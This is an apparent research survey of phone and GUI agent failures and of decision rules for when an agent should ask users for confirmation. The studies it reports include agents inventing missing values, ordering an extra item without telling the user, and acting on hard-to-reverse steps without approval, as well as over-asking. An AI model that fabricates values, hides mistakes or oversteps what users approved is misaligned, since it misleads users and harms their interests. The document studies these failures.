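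| Type of request | Number | AutoGLM, original | AutoGLM, rewritten | Qwen3-VL-Flash, original | Qwen3-VL-Flash, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | 38 | 16 | 23 | 10 | 18 |
| Indirect | 19 | 6 | 12 | 5 | 9 |
| Clear and explicit | 18 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Unclear reference | 13 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Hesitation or correction | 12 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 100 | 37 | 61 | 23 | 46 |

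Rewriting the requests helped a great deal, but removing ambiguity can't explain the whole gain. Both models also completed four more of the requests that were already clear, perhaps because the new versions named the action more directly or because results vary from run to run. AutoGLM did worse on the original clear requests (5 of 18) than on those with a missing detail (16 of 38), so task difficulty must matter too.

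Zhan and colleagues then examined all 63 of AutoGLM's failures in the 130 tasks that ran on live apps:

| Main cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the intent or the limits of what it could do | 36 | 57.1% |
| Planned badly or lost track of progress | 21 | 33.3% |
| Made wrong assumptions about the phone, such as which apps it had | 4 | 6.4% |
| Located an element wrongly or produced a faulty action | 2 | 3.2% |

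In this sample, misunderstanding the request caused far more failures than missing a button. But not all of the 36 failures involved an inferred value. Some happened because AutoGLM kept searching for a function it could not use, for example because it lacked permission. In others, it took a remark about low volume as a question to answer, or decided what "this" meant without enough evidence. The researchers gave each agent a single request and no way to ask about it, so AutoGLM had to guess or fail.

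ElderBench also did not reliably check whether the guesses were right. On live apps, an AI judge looked at screenshots and the app in use, but it had no list of what the speaker wanted. If a request left out a detail, the judge could pass any plausible choice. An agent that accepted a default could therefore pass ElderBench, while AmbiBench is designed to fail it.

### The case for guessing and the reply

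One reason for an agent to infer missing values is that people delegate tasks to save themselves work. A user who has to specify the burger, side, drink, size, ice and address has already done much of the work of ordering. Ning and colleagues argue that asking for details the history already establishes "defeats the purpose of autonomy". The older adults' requests support this view, because an agent that acted only on complete instructions would have to question these speakers about many of their requests, including some whose meaning is obvious to another person.

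People also don't have a preference about everything. A user may be happy with whichever drink comes with the meal, and asking would only annoy them.

The result often doesn't show whether a value was a good guess or a bad one. If the agent calculates the distance to Tianjin from Shanghai, the user may see only a number of kilometres. A cola in the cart looks the same whether the agent based the choice on the user's last ten orders or on nothing. If the user doesn't complain, the agent can't tell whether the choice was right or the user didn't notice. A developer who counts only correct results will also reward lucky guesses, such as those that Kimi K3 probably made, and may end up with an agent that guesses more often.

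The objection is strongest for invented values and for tastes inferred from what most people like, and weaker for values based on past behaviour, because someone can check the history. An agent could make its guesses easier to check by recording where each value came from and showing this to the user, for example "Coke Zero, as in your last five orders" or "medium, the app's default". The assistant in *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* does part of this. It bases its conclusions on observed events or stored information, estimates its confidence in them, and leaves payments, bookings and messages for the user to confirm. A record of sources would let the user see that "Shanghai" had none, unless the agent had invented a source too.

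## How often each error occurs, and why the counts differ

In ElderBench, a wrongly located element or a faulty action caused about 3 percent of AutoGLM's failures on live apps. In a November 2026 study of another phone agent, Qwen3-VL-8B, visual errors caused 39 percent of the failures on one set of tasks. Both figures can be right, because researchers sort failures into different categories and, when a run contains several errors, don't always count the same one. They also test different agents, and some use requests that leave out more of what the user wants.

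Some researchers collect failures from users' reports, which can include problems that no test looks for. Others examine failed test runs, which leave a record that someone can check step by step.

### What users report

In *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied agents that operate screens, mostly for web tasks. They read 1,850 Reddit posts, kept the 221 that described unwanted results, and interviewed 14 people who had used such agents. They sorted the problems into four stages: input (understanding and planning), action (operating the screen), output (the results), and feedback (error handling and the user's attempts to adjust instructions).

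Most element errors are in the action stage. One interviewee found that the agent became less accurate as buttons got smaller. Another asked for the Edge browser, and the agent opened Feishu, an app that looks similar.

Value errors are spread over all four stages:

- Input: an agent failed to recognise a message's recipient because the contact's profile name differed from the name the user had given them.
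- Action: an agent accidentally ordered two items and did not tell the user.
- Output: an agent selected the 18th and 27th for a flight search instead of the 19th and 26th.
- Feedback: an agent entered "example" as an address because the user had not supplied one.

Counting wrong values would therefore mean going through every stage again. Even some misses are outside the action stage. One user reported that when the agent gave the point (637, 20), the tap went to (1274, 40). Both coordinates exactly doubled, so this was probably a scaling fault, but the researchers discuss it under output.

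The study is a good source of examples, but it can't give an error rate, because the researchers kept only posts about problems.

Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026) did a larger study, *Babysitting AI Agents*. They developed MANDATE, a set of 23 categories for the ways an agent can depart from what a user expected when handing over a task. They drew the first categories from 120 posts and added six more after a language model searched a larger sample for gaps. They then used GPT-5.1 to label 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dating from January 2025 to June 2026, and it found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. On a sample that two researchers also labelled, it was rarely wrong when it reported a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures the researchers had found.

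The most common category was continuing without making progress, at 15.4 percent of instances. Breaking an explicit instruction made up 13.0 percent, and departing from the expected procedure, such as an agreed plan, made up 11.5 percent.

MANDATE has no category for element errors. Mittal and colleagues excluded failures that only showed a lack of ability, so they probably wouldn't count a post about an agent that kept missing a button.

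It has no category for wrong values either. The nearest is "instruction violation", which covers instructions about how to do the work, such as "run tests first". An agent could follow every such instruction and still order a large pizza for someone who wanted a small one. Another category, "confidence miscalibration" (3.6 percent), includes failing to point out an assumption. It would cover an agent that presented an inferred value as a fact, but it also covers any other overconfident answer.

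The categories fit acting without approval much better. "Under-escalation", which means taking a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking, made up 4.2 percent of instances. "Over-escalation", which means asking when the agent should have gone ahead, made up 1.2 percent. The under-escalation figure leaves out some related cases. If a user tells an agent to ask before editing and it doesn't, that can count as an instruction violation instead. Doing work that nobody requested is a separate category, at 7.5 percent.

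Users reported agents failing to ask a necessary question 3.4 times as often as asking an unnecessary one (276 instances against 81). But someone who has lost files has more reason to write a post than someone who had to tap "Yes" unnecessarily, so failing to ask may not actually be more common.

A survey by Mittal and colleagues supports this caution. They showed 73 experienced users descriptions and examples of five categories each, so 14 to 17 people rated each category. Participants rated unnecessary questions among the least serious failures, at about 1.9 out of 5. The ranking of categories by number of Reddit reports was also almost unrelated to the ranking by how many participants had experienced them (a correlation of 0.03, where 1 would mean identical rankings). For example, 13 of 16 participants had encountered an agent that flattered or apologised too much, but this made up only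 1.3 percent of the Reddit instances. The researchers used the posts to find out which failures exist, not to estimate how common they are.

Programmers also make up a large share of both groups. Three coding communities supplied 74 percent of the posts that described failures, and 45 percent of the survey participants worked in software engineering. A programmer can often compare an agent's changes with the previous version and discard them, as one participant did, but a phone user can't take back a message that someone has already read.

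### What failed test runs show

The figure of 39 percent comes from He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MobileWeave*. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on tasks in a simulated phone and compared the result, MobileWeave-8B, with the original model. To see which failures had become rarer, they used five categories from MobileBench-OL, a Chinese benchmark for phone agents:

- Visual grounding failure: the agent acts on the wrong element or location, or misreads something visible on the screen.
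- Function navigation failure: the agent knows which function it needs but can't reach it.
- Reasoning and planning failure: the agent misunderstands the task, makes a bad plan or draws a false conclusion about the phone.
- Attribute omission or error: the agent attempts the right subtask on the right object, but a detail is missing or wrong.
- Subtask omission: the agent never attempts part of the task.

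Each failed run received one label for its decisive error, the earliest error that the agent never corrected and without which the task would have been on track to succeed. GPT-6 Astra chose the label after reviewing the screenshots and actions. Two of the researchers labeled 50 of the runs without seeing the model's labels. One agreed with the model on 94 percent of these runs and the other on 96 percent, and the researchers agreed with each other on 90 percent.

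The table gives the results for two sets of phone tasks, AndroidWorld and AndroidLab:

| Decisive error | AndroidWorld, Qwen3-VL-8B | AndroidWorld, MobileWeave-8B | AndroidLab, Qwen3-VL-8B | AndroidLab, MobileWeave-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | 47 (39%) | 36 (37%) | 45 (29%) | 22 (22%) |
| Reasoning and planning | 45 (37%) | 42 (43%) | 65 (41%) | 47 (47%) |
| Function navigation | 14 (11%) | 8 (8%) | 26 (17%) | 17 (17%) |
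| Attribute omission or error | 16 (13%) | 11 (11%) | 21 (13%) | 15 (15%) |
| Subtask omission | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed runs | 122 of 232 | 97 of 232 | 157 of 276 | 101 of 276 |

Visual grounding failures outnumber attribute errors in every column, by between 1.5 and 3.3 to one. But the visual grounding failures include some wrong values, because an agent that misreads a date on the screen then uses the wrong date. Other wrong values are counted as reasoning failures. In one run, Qwen3-VL-8B had to paste text into a note but typed "Pasted content here" instead. That run was labelled a reasoning failure, although the agent had also invented the note's contents.

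We can't tell from these labels which error is more common, because the reasoning group is large enough to change the answer. Under the extreme assumption that every navigation failure was an element error and every reasoning failure led to a wrong value, Qwen3-VL-8B would have made 61 element errors and 61 value errors on AndroidWorld. On AndroidLab, there would be 71 element errors and 86 value errors.

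He and colleagues also ran a test that largely removes the difficulty of operating the app. They trained a version of the model only on tasks with a single goal, then found 42 combined tasks that it rarely completed even though it could reliably do each part alone. Each of the 42 tasks ran eight times, and about 305 of the 336 runs failed. The researchers assigned one cause to each failure from the logged screens and the values that each part should have produced:

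| Cause | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| Finished or began one part but never reached the next | 126 |
| Acted on the wrong object | 75 |
| Skipped a part | 60 |
| Carried the wrong value into the next part | 38 |

One task was to use an alarm's label as the new title of a calendar event. The agent found the alarm but wrote the event's name into it and never opened the calendar. This was counted as a wrong object, although the text was wrong too, so the count of 38 wrong values is a minimum. The agent tapped the alarm accurately but chose the wrong item to change, which is closer to a wrong value than to an element error. After further training on 200 tasks whose parts depended on each other, wrong objects fell to 30 and wrong values to 20.

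Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *GUITAR*, counted failed steps instead of failed runs. They tested eight open agents on three phone apps and three websites, and grouped screens that served the same purpose even if they looked different. On average, 20 percent of these groups accounted for 60 percent of the failures. The researchers then examined representative failures from the most troublesome groups by hand:

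| Category | Share | What the agent got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 28.7% | Whether the task was finished |
| State perception | 27.3% | Whether its last action had changed anything |
| Instruction grounding | 18.2% | How to carry out a request with several conditions |
| Interaction knowledge | 11.2% | How a particular control works, such as a filter |
| Others | 14.6% | |

None of these categories covers only missed buttons or only wrong values. The shares are also for the hardest screens, so they may not hold for an agent's failures in general.

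*PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name that lets a user see and correct an agent's plan while the agent works. The researchers took 38 browser and desktop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed in earlier tests and ran them without human help. The agent did not fully complete 26 of them. The researchers found execution drift, in which the agent gradually departs from the task, in 12 of these runs, perception errors in seven, inaccurate actions in five, misread states of the screen or document in five, and missing context in two.

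These numbers add up to more than 26 because a run could have several causes. In both perception errors and inaccurate actions, the agent had the right intention but selected the wrong element. Together they affected between seven and 12 runs, depending on how many runs had both. One of the researchers then reran the 26 tasks and stepped in with short corrections, and 23 of the tasks improved. Most of the wrong selections were easy to fix with a sentence or a mark on the screenshot, although the researcher knew what the agent should have done.

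The next table sets out the nearest equivalents to the two errors in each study:

| Study | Failures counted | Who or what assigned the labels | Nearest to an element error | Nearest to a value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mittal and colleagues | 6,623 instances in Reddit posts | GPT-5.1 | Excluded | No separate category |
| He and colleagues, AndroidWorld and AndroidLab | 477 runs | GPT-6 Astra | Visual grounding, 22–39% | Attribute omission or error, 11–15% |
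| He and colleagues, combined tasks | About 305 runs | Researchers, from logs and correct values | No separate category | Wrong object, 25%; wrong value, 12% |
| Zhang and colleagues (*GUITAR*) | Failed steps on the hardest screens | Researchers | Interaction knowledge, 11% | Instruction grounding, 18% |
| Venkatesan and colleagues | 26 runs | Researchers | Perception or inaccurate action, 27–46% | Missing context, 8% |

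### One failed alarm in two schemes

A single run from AndroidLab shows how much error counts depend on the categories used. The user wanted an alarm at 10:30 PM on Saturdays and Sundays, with the label "Watch Football Games". Qwen3-VL-8B set the time to 10:30 but confirmed it with AM still selected. It then chose only Sunday. A few steps later it tapped the time again to change AM to PM, but pressed "OK" without switching. The final alarm was set for 10:30 AM on Sundays.

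He and colleagues give this run as an example of an attribute error. The agent was setting the right alarm but got two details wrong, and they list AM/PM and repeat days as typical attributes in their instructions to GPT-6 Astra. By their rule, the decisive error was confirming the time with AM selected, because the agent never corrected it.

*GUITAR* does not include this run, but its definitions would put the run's two errors in different categories. The missing Saturday fits instruction grounding, since the agent carried out only some of the user's conditions. The failed attempt to change AM to PM fits interaction knowledge, which covers trouble with particular controls, including switches between modes.

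When the agent reopened the time, it was apparently trying to set PM, as the user wanted, but it pressed the wrong control, which is an element error. The cause of the first mistake is less clear, because the agent may have forgotten about PM or may not have noticed that AM was selected. This is a value error if judged by the finished alarm, but at least part of it is an element error given what the agent was trying to do.

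### Why the shares disagree

Error counts can differ depending on which errors researchers record, even when they agree on what happened. Suppose an agent opens an advertisement by mistake and closes it, adds a medium pizza instead of a small one, and then misses the checkout button until it runs out of steps. A researcher who counts only the first error will record a wrong element. One who uses the rule in *MobileWeave* will record a wrong value, because the agent corrected its first mistake and the medium pizza came before the missed button. One who counts every error will record two wrong elements and one wrong value.

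Leaving out corrected errors probably raises the share of value errors, because agents in GUI-RobustEval recovered from using the wrong button far more often than from working on the wrong file or other data.

Researchers also disagree about how to classify an accurate tap on the wrong thing. In an example from Park and colleagues, an agent tapped the shop's name instead of "Track package". Under one of the tie-breaking rules that GPT-6 Astra followed, this could count as a visual grounding failure, because the right button was visible. If the right button had been on another screen, it would have been a navigation failure. Someone else could reasonably call it a reasoning failure, since the agent saw the shop's name and hit it, but was wrong about what tapping it would do. Counting such cases as visual grounding failures makes agents seem worse at locating things on the screen than they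 are.

The wording of the tasks affects how many value errors are possible, because an agent has nothing to infer when a request states every detail. He and colleagues also used MobileWorld, but only the tasks that an agent can complete through the screen without asking the user anything. On ElderBench and iPrefBench, which include many incomplete requests, AutoGLM failed mostly through misunderstandings and Claude Opus 5 mostly through wrong values.

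A study of failures also leaves out any wrong value in a run that was judged successful, and a judge that doesn't know what the user wanted may not notice the error. Most missed taps eventually stop a task or leave visible damage, so these studies probably undercount value errors more than element errors.

Finally, an agent's training can change which error is more common on a given task. Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of UI-TARS-7B, one trained only on examples and one also trained on comparisons between better and worse answers. In a maps app, each version had one especially troublesome screen that the other did not. The version trained only on examples failed on the route map, mostly by misjudging the map or selecting the wrong target. The other failed on the search for a starting point, mostly by entering the wrong location. This is a small example, as the two versions otherwise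 had trouble with many of the same screens.

The mix of errors could be quite different for the most capable models. He et al. report that GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, completed 90.5 percent of AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 47.4 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B, so it would avoid most of the failures they counted.

According to Mittal and colleagues, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31 to 21 percent of the instances users reported over about 18 months, while the share involving wasted resources or failure to stop at the right time rose. They suggest that models became better at following instructions and that users then gave them longer tasks. A failure's share also depends on how often people report other failures, so it can fall even if the failure hasn't become rarer.

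### Which error is more common

Element errors seem to be more common than attribute errors when small open models do tasks that state the details. Visual grounding failures outnumbered attribute errors on both AndroidWorld and AndroidLab, and the desktop runs from Venkatesan and colleagues suggest the same pattern. The difference is uncertain because so many failures are classed as reasoning errors, some of which involve wrong values.

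For capable agents given incomplete requests, wrong values are probably a larger problem than wrong taps. The iPrefBench results for Claude Opus 5 are the best evidence for this. VASTA also had more value errors than element errors, 13 to one, but its users had shown it where to tap.

As models improve, wrong taps should become rarer, and wrong values may make up more of the remaining failures. The results from MobileWeave-8B only partly support this. On AndroidLab, training reduced the ratio of visual grounding failures to attribute errors from 2.1 to 1.5, but on AndroidWorld the ratio rose from 2.9 to 3.3.

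A fair comparison would need a record of what the user wanted, what the agent aimed at and what it entered, for both successful and failed runs. The VASTA study came close to this. Counting only its failed runs would have missed six of the 13 imperfect values.

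## When a question is worth the interruption

Whether a question is worth asking depends on how likely an error is, how much harm it would do, whether the user would catch it and how much trouble the question causes. An agent could prevent many wrong taps and values by asking the user to approve every step, but most of its questions would be about steps it already had right.

### The rule for a single step

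Suppose an agent is about to take one step, such as tapping "Medium", and can either take it silently or ask for confirmation first. Four quantities matter:

- *p* is the chance that the step is right.
- *L* is the loss if a wrong step goes ahead.
- *d* is the chance that the user catches the error when asked.
- *c* is the cost of asking, which the user pays whether or not the step is right.

The argument for asking has three premises:

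1. If the agent acts silently, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*.
2. If the agent asks, the user pays *c*, and a wrong step goes ahead only if the user misses the error. The expected loss is *c* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L*.
3. The agent should choose the option with the lower expected loss.

Asking therefore prevents an average loss of *d*(1 − *p*)*L*, and the agent should ask when

*d*(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

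Premise 2 holds only if a user who catches an error can correct it with no extra time or effort, and never rejects a correct step. Premise 3 is disputable because many people would rather answer a lot of short questions than run a small risk of a large loss, even if the two are equally bad on average. An agent can allow for this by using a higher *L* for serious errors.

To compare errors with interruptions, both must be measured in the same unit, such as seconds of the user's time. Suppose an agent drafts a message and leaves it in the text box for the user to send. It gets 90 percent of drafts right, and fixing a wrong one takes ten seconds. A question takes five seconds to answer, and the user catches 80 percent of errors when asked. Asking would save an average of 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 seconds, which is less than the five seconds needed to answer, so the agent should leave the draft without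 asking.

Suppose the agent is about to send 50 euros to a contact called Anna. It picks the right Anna 99 percent of the time, but getting the money back from the wrong one takes an hour of phone calls, or 3,600 seconds. With the same *d* and *c*, asking saves an average of 0.8 × 0.01 × 3,600 = 28.8 seconds. The agent should ask, even though it is ten times less likely to be wrong than with the draft. It should send the money without asking only if it is right more than 99.8 percent of the time.

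The rule gives an odd result when users rarely catch errors. If *d* were 0.1 instead of 0.8, asking about the payment would save only 3.6 seconds, so by the rule the agent should not ask, even though the payment would be as risky as before. The agent would do better to make the error easier to see, for example by showing Anna's surname and photograph, or to have the user make the payment.

The agent also needs an estimate of *p*. For a tap, the estimate could come from repeated clicks, as in SafeGround. If it is too high, the agent will ask too rarely.

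### Asking as a middle option

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applies this kind of reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and helped schedule meetings. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to see the calendar or make an appointment. It then opened the calendar, asked the user or did nothing.

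Horvitz gave each outcome a utility, a score from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. An option's expected utility is its score if the user wants the service times the probability of that, plus its score if the user does not want it times the remaining probability. For example, the scores might be:

| Option | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1 | 0 |
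| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.8 |

With these scores, LookOut should do nothing if the probability is below about 29 percent, ask if it is between 29 and 75 percent, and act if it is above 75 percent. Asking is not the best outcome in either column, but it is a good compromise when the program is unsure.

A phone agent already has a request, so it usually chooses between acting and asking. The one-step rule is Horvitz's threshold between those two options, with losses in place of scores. Acting without asking has a loss of zero if the step is right and *L* if it is wrong. Asking has a loss of *c*, plus an average of (1 − *d*)*L* if the step was wrong.

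The thresholds also depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, so LookOut would need a higher probability that the user wants one before opening it. Horvitz found that people took longer to be ready for help when a message was longer, so LookOut waited longer before offering it.

Another of Horvitz's principles is that an uncertain program should do less, but do it correctly. If LookOut could not identify the exact time of a meeting, it showed the relevant week and left the user to choose. Similarly, a phone agent that is unsure which Anna to pay could open the contact list with both Annas visible. The user then taps once, which may take no longer than answering a question.

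### Explicit and implicit confirmation

Designers of telephone booking systems had a similar problem because speech recognition often failed. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) distinguishes two ways for a system to check what it heard. In explicit confirmation, the system repeats the details of a flight and asks "Is that correct?" In implicit confirmation, it includes what it heard in its next question, such as "When do you want to travel to Shanghai?" The user can correct the destination but doesn't have to confirm it.

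Explicit confirmation makes errors easier to correct, because the user only has to say no, but it is slow and awkward. Jurafsky and Martin therefore describe a scheme with three thresholds. The system rejects what it heard if its confidence is very low, confirms explicitly if it is somewhat higher, confirms implicitly if it is high, and doesn't confirm at all if it is very high. VASTA's two thresholds for recognising a task were a simpler version of this scheme. Such thresholds depend only on confidence, so a system would treat a payment and a song request the same way if it were equally unsure of both.

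*Making grounding decisions* (Skantze, 2007) also considered the consequences of being wrong. In dialogue research, "grounding" means establishing that both sides have understood each other. Skantze used 2,007 utterances from 16 people as a spoken dialogue system guided them through a virtual city. He measured the consequences in syllables because the total number of syllables in a conversation was the best predictor of user satisfaction.

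If the system misheard a destination, such as a cash machine, it could guide the user to the wrong place, which added about 262 syllables to the dialogue. Mishearing "two" in "I can see a two storey building" added only about 11 on average, because that detail did little to narrow down the user's location. By Skantze's formulas, the system should accept the destination without confirmation only if it is at least 96 percent sure, but can accept "two" at about 71 percent. Below that level, it should ignore the word instead of using syllables to confirm it.

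Implicit confirmation worked badly in this system. Users failed to correct 82 percent of the errors it repeated in passing, so *d* was only 0.18. Skantze suggests that users often did not realise the system was checking, partly because its voice lacked suitable intonation. The figure comes from one early system, but the risk also applies to a phone agent that says "Ordering your medium pizza. Which address should I use?" The user may answer the address question without noticing the size.

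### Questions with more than two answers

The one-step rule covers approval of a choice the agent has already made. A clarifying question can have many answers, and the agent may do something different after each. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, handle this by comparing the best result the agent can expect now with the best it can expect after an answer:

VoI(*q*) = *V*<sub>post</sub>(*q*) − *V*<sub>now</sub>

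Here VoI(*q*) is the value of the information from question *q*. *V*<sub>now</sub> is the expected utility of the best action given the agent's current beliefs. *V*<sub>post</sub>(*q*) is the expected utility of the best action once the user has answered *q*, averaged over the possible answers. The agent asks the question with the highest VoI if that value exceeds *c*.

Suppose an agent estimates a 50 percent chance that a user wants a small pizza, 30 percent a medium and 20 percent a large. If the right size is worth 10 points and a wrong one nothing, ordering a small has an expected value of 5 points. A truthful answer from the user would raise this to 10, so asking is worth 5 points. But if the shop has only mediums left and the user wants a pizza anyway, the agent will order a medium whatever the answer. Asking is then worth nothing, even though the agent is just as unsure which size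 the user prefers. An agent that asks whenever its confidence is low would waste the user's time here.

Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, choosing flights and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. However, the researchers supplied the values, such as making a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. On a phone, the agent has to estimate both how much a question would burden the user and how much harm an error would do.

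Questions also differ in how much trouble they cause. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) counts each question and adds a penalty if it is demanding or avoidable. An AI judge rates how useful the answer is likely to be, and the avoidability penalty rises as that score falls, from 0.2 for a score of 8 out of 10 to 0.8 for a score of 2. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier studies in which the timing of an interruption affected people's performance, and in which they needed time to recover from it. A question about pizza size is little trouble just after the user has made the request, but more once the user has put the phone away and started driving.

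### What makes an error costly

To estimate *L*, an agent has to predict what an action will do outside the screen. *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024) classifies these effects using ten general categories, including effects on the user, effects on other people and reversibility (how easily someone can undo the action). The researchers developed the classification at Apple, with help from 12 experts in workshops.

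The researchers began with three levels of reversibility, but the workshops showed that this was too simple. The final version has five:

| How the user can undo the action | Example |
|---|---|
| Immediately, in one step | Turning dark mode off again |
| In several steps | Restoring a deleted account after proving ownership |
| Only within a time limit | Retracting a message within two minutes |
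| In different ways at different stages | Cancelling an order before it ships, or returning it afterwards |
| Only with outside help | Having customer service restore an account |

Undoing an action may not remove all its effects. A cancelled order can still produce confirmation emails, and someone may have read a message before the sender retracted it. As the workshop participants noted, other people can't "unsee" sensitive information.

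The loss also depends on how soon the user notices the error. One participant accidentally changed the difficulty level in a language-learning app and did not notice at first, so the change affected her learning for longer. If a command to turn off a garden's watering system fails without notice, the user may find out only from the water bill. A delay can also make a reversible error harder to undo, if a message passes its two-minute limit or an order ships.

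How easily an action can be reversed doesn't determine how much harm it does. A one-euro payment to the wrong person may be impossible to reverse but does little damage. A user can change a privacy setting back in seconds, but strangers may already have copied the photographs it exposed. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes of reversibility but warns against using them as a substitute for judging severity. Its default is to ask the user before actions in the three highest classes.

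An agent can sometimes reduce *L* instead of asking. *CoAgent* (2026) describes software tools that, before acting, save whatever they would need to undo the action, such as a copy of a database they are about to delete. A phone agent could likewise copy a note before deleting it. But this doesn't work for external emails and payments, which according to *CoAgent* "admit no reverse at any cost".

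Often the best an agent can do after such an error is compensate for it, for example by sending a correction after a wrong message. *Task-State Governance* (2026) distinguishes compensation from undoing. It proposes that an agent's interface mark the effects it can't reverse, so that an "undo" button doesn't give the user false confidence.

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, human raters classed an action as having minimal impact if they would let an agent do it automatically, moderate impact if they would want to confirm it, and significant impact if they would want to do it themselves. Permanently deleting an account is a typical example of significant impact. Leaving the action to the user adds a third option to the one-step rule. This option makes sense when *L* is very high or users are unlikely to catch the error in a confirmation.

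In one study, 15 people recorded phone actions they would be uncomfortable leaving to an agent. Raters judged that 27 percent of the 209 usable recordings had minimal impact, 49 percent moderate and 24 percent significant. In two existing collections of phone tasks, far fewer had at least moderate impact: 7.8 percent in AndroidControl and 1.9 percent in MoTIF. These collections consist mostly of browsing and searching, so they probably understate how often a real assistant would need to ask.

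The five models that Zhang and colleagues tested were poor at predicting these ratings. The best, a version of GPT-4, chose the right level for 58 percent of the new recordings, compared with 49 percent for always answering "moderate". The models often overestimated the impact, which would make an agent ask too many questions. GPT-4, for example, rated clearing a calculator's empty history as significant. These models are now several generations old, but people also find the task difficult. Two raters agreed on the overall impact level 95 percent of the time, but on reversibility only 55.5 percent.

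### When to check a task with many steps

An agent ordering a pizza has to decide whether and how often to check with the user. If it checks only at the end, an early mistake can spoil all the later steps, but checking after every tap takes the user about as much effort as placing the order themselves. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) developed a method for choosing when to check so that the user spends the least total time.

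They first watched eight people supervise three commercial or openly available agents on tasks such as booking travel and filling a shopping cart. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When the result was wrong, participants usually went through four stages:

1. Confirm: compare the result with the request.
2. Diagnose: go through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake.
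3. Correct: tell the agent what to do instead.
4. Redo: wait while the agent repeats the work from the mistake onwards.

The model calculates the expected time for this cycle. Suppose a task has *N* steps and the user has verified the first *i*. If the next check comes after step *j*, the expected time to finish is *T*(*i*, *j*). Let *V*(*i*) be the lowest value of *T*(*i*, *j*) for any choice of *j*, with *V*(*N*) = 0 because the task is then finished. If all steps are equally reliable and take the same time, the formula is:

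*T*(*i*, *j*) = *t*<sub>confirm</sub> + *p*<sup>*j*−*i*</sup> *V*(*j*) + Σ *p*<sup>*m*−*i*−1</sup>(1 − *p*) [(*m* − *i*)*t*<sub>diagnose</sub> + *t*<sub>correct</sub> + (*j* − *m* + 1)*t*<sub>redo</sub> + *V*(*m* − 1)]

The sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j* at which the first mistake could occur. The user always spends time confirming. If all the steps since the last check were right, the task continues from step *j*. If the first mistake was at step *m*, the user inspects the steps up to *m* and corrects the mistake, the agent redoes steps *m* to *j*, and the calculation continues from step *m* − 1, the last one known to be right. The repeated steps can fail again, so the formula refers to itself (a recursion).

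The method finds the best schedule with dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving smaller ones and storing the results. It starts at the end of the task, where there must always be a check, and works backwards. For each step, it compares every possible place for the next check and keeps the best. A 16-step task has 32,768 possible schedules, but the method only has to evaluate 136 possible intervals between consecutive checks. It can leave out correction time because the user has to correct each error no matter when the check happens.

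### A two-step example

Take a task with two steps, where confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each cost one unit. When the user has already verified step 1, only the check at the end remains. It costs 1, and if step 2 was wrong, the user inspects it, the agent redoes it and the user has to check again:

*V*(1) = 1 + (1 − *p*)(2 + *V*(1))

At *p* = 0.9, this gives *V*(1) = 1.33. Now compare the two places for the first check.

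- **At the end:** The check costs 1. There is a 10 percent chance that step 1 was wrong, which means one inspection, two redone steps and starting again. There is a 9 percent chance that only step 2 was wrong, which means two inspections, one redone step and continuing from step 1. So *V*(0) = 1 + 0.1(3 + *V*(0)) + 0.09(3 + 1.33), which gives 1.88.
- **After step 1:** The check costs 1. There is a 90 percent chance of continuing to step 2 and a 10 percent chance of one inspection, one redone step and starting again. The total is 1 + 0.9 × 1.33 + 0.1(2 + 1.88) = 2.59.

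A single check at the end is better. At *p* = 0.5, *V*(1) rises to 4 and checking after step 1 becomes better. Checking after step 1 gives *V*(0) = 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.5(2 + *V*(0)), so *V*(0) = 8. Waiting until the end gives 1 + 0.5(3 + 8) + 0.25(3 + 4) = 8.25. Both comparisons assume that the agent uses the better schedule if it has to start again. The two schedules are equally good when *p* is about 0.618. Above that value, even a fairly unreliable agent should check only once in a task this short.

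Errors accumulate in longer tasks. In a simulated 16-step task with more realistic times, Zhou and colleagues found that the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when *p* was 0.70 or lower, but only a single check, at the end, when *p* was 0.99. When some steps were less reliable than others, the method put more checks among the less reliable ones.

### Testing the schedule with users

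Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played Overcooked, a cooking video game. Each participant did every kind of task once with checks on the calculated schedule and once with a single check at the end. The agents made their mistakes at the same point in both versions.

The calculated schedule reduced the average time by 13.54 percent, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. Of the 48 users, 39 (81 percent) preferred it and seven preferred a single check at the end. Participants spent more time confirming, but less time looking for mistakes and waiting for the agent to repeat its work.

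The extra checks reduced the time by about 29 percent when the mistake came early and 2 percent when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 percent when it came late. Wrong values often arise early, when the agent reads the request, so these results support checking doubtful values at the start.

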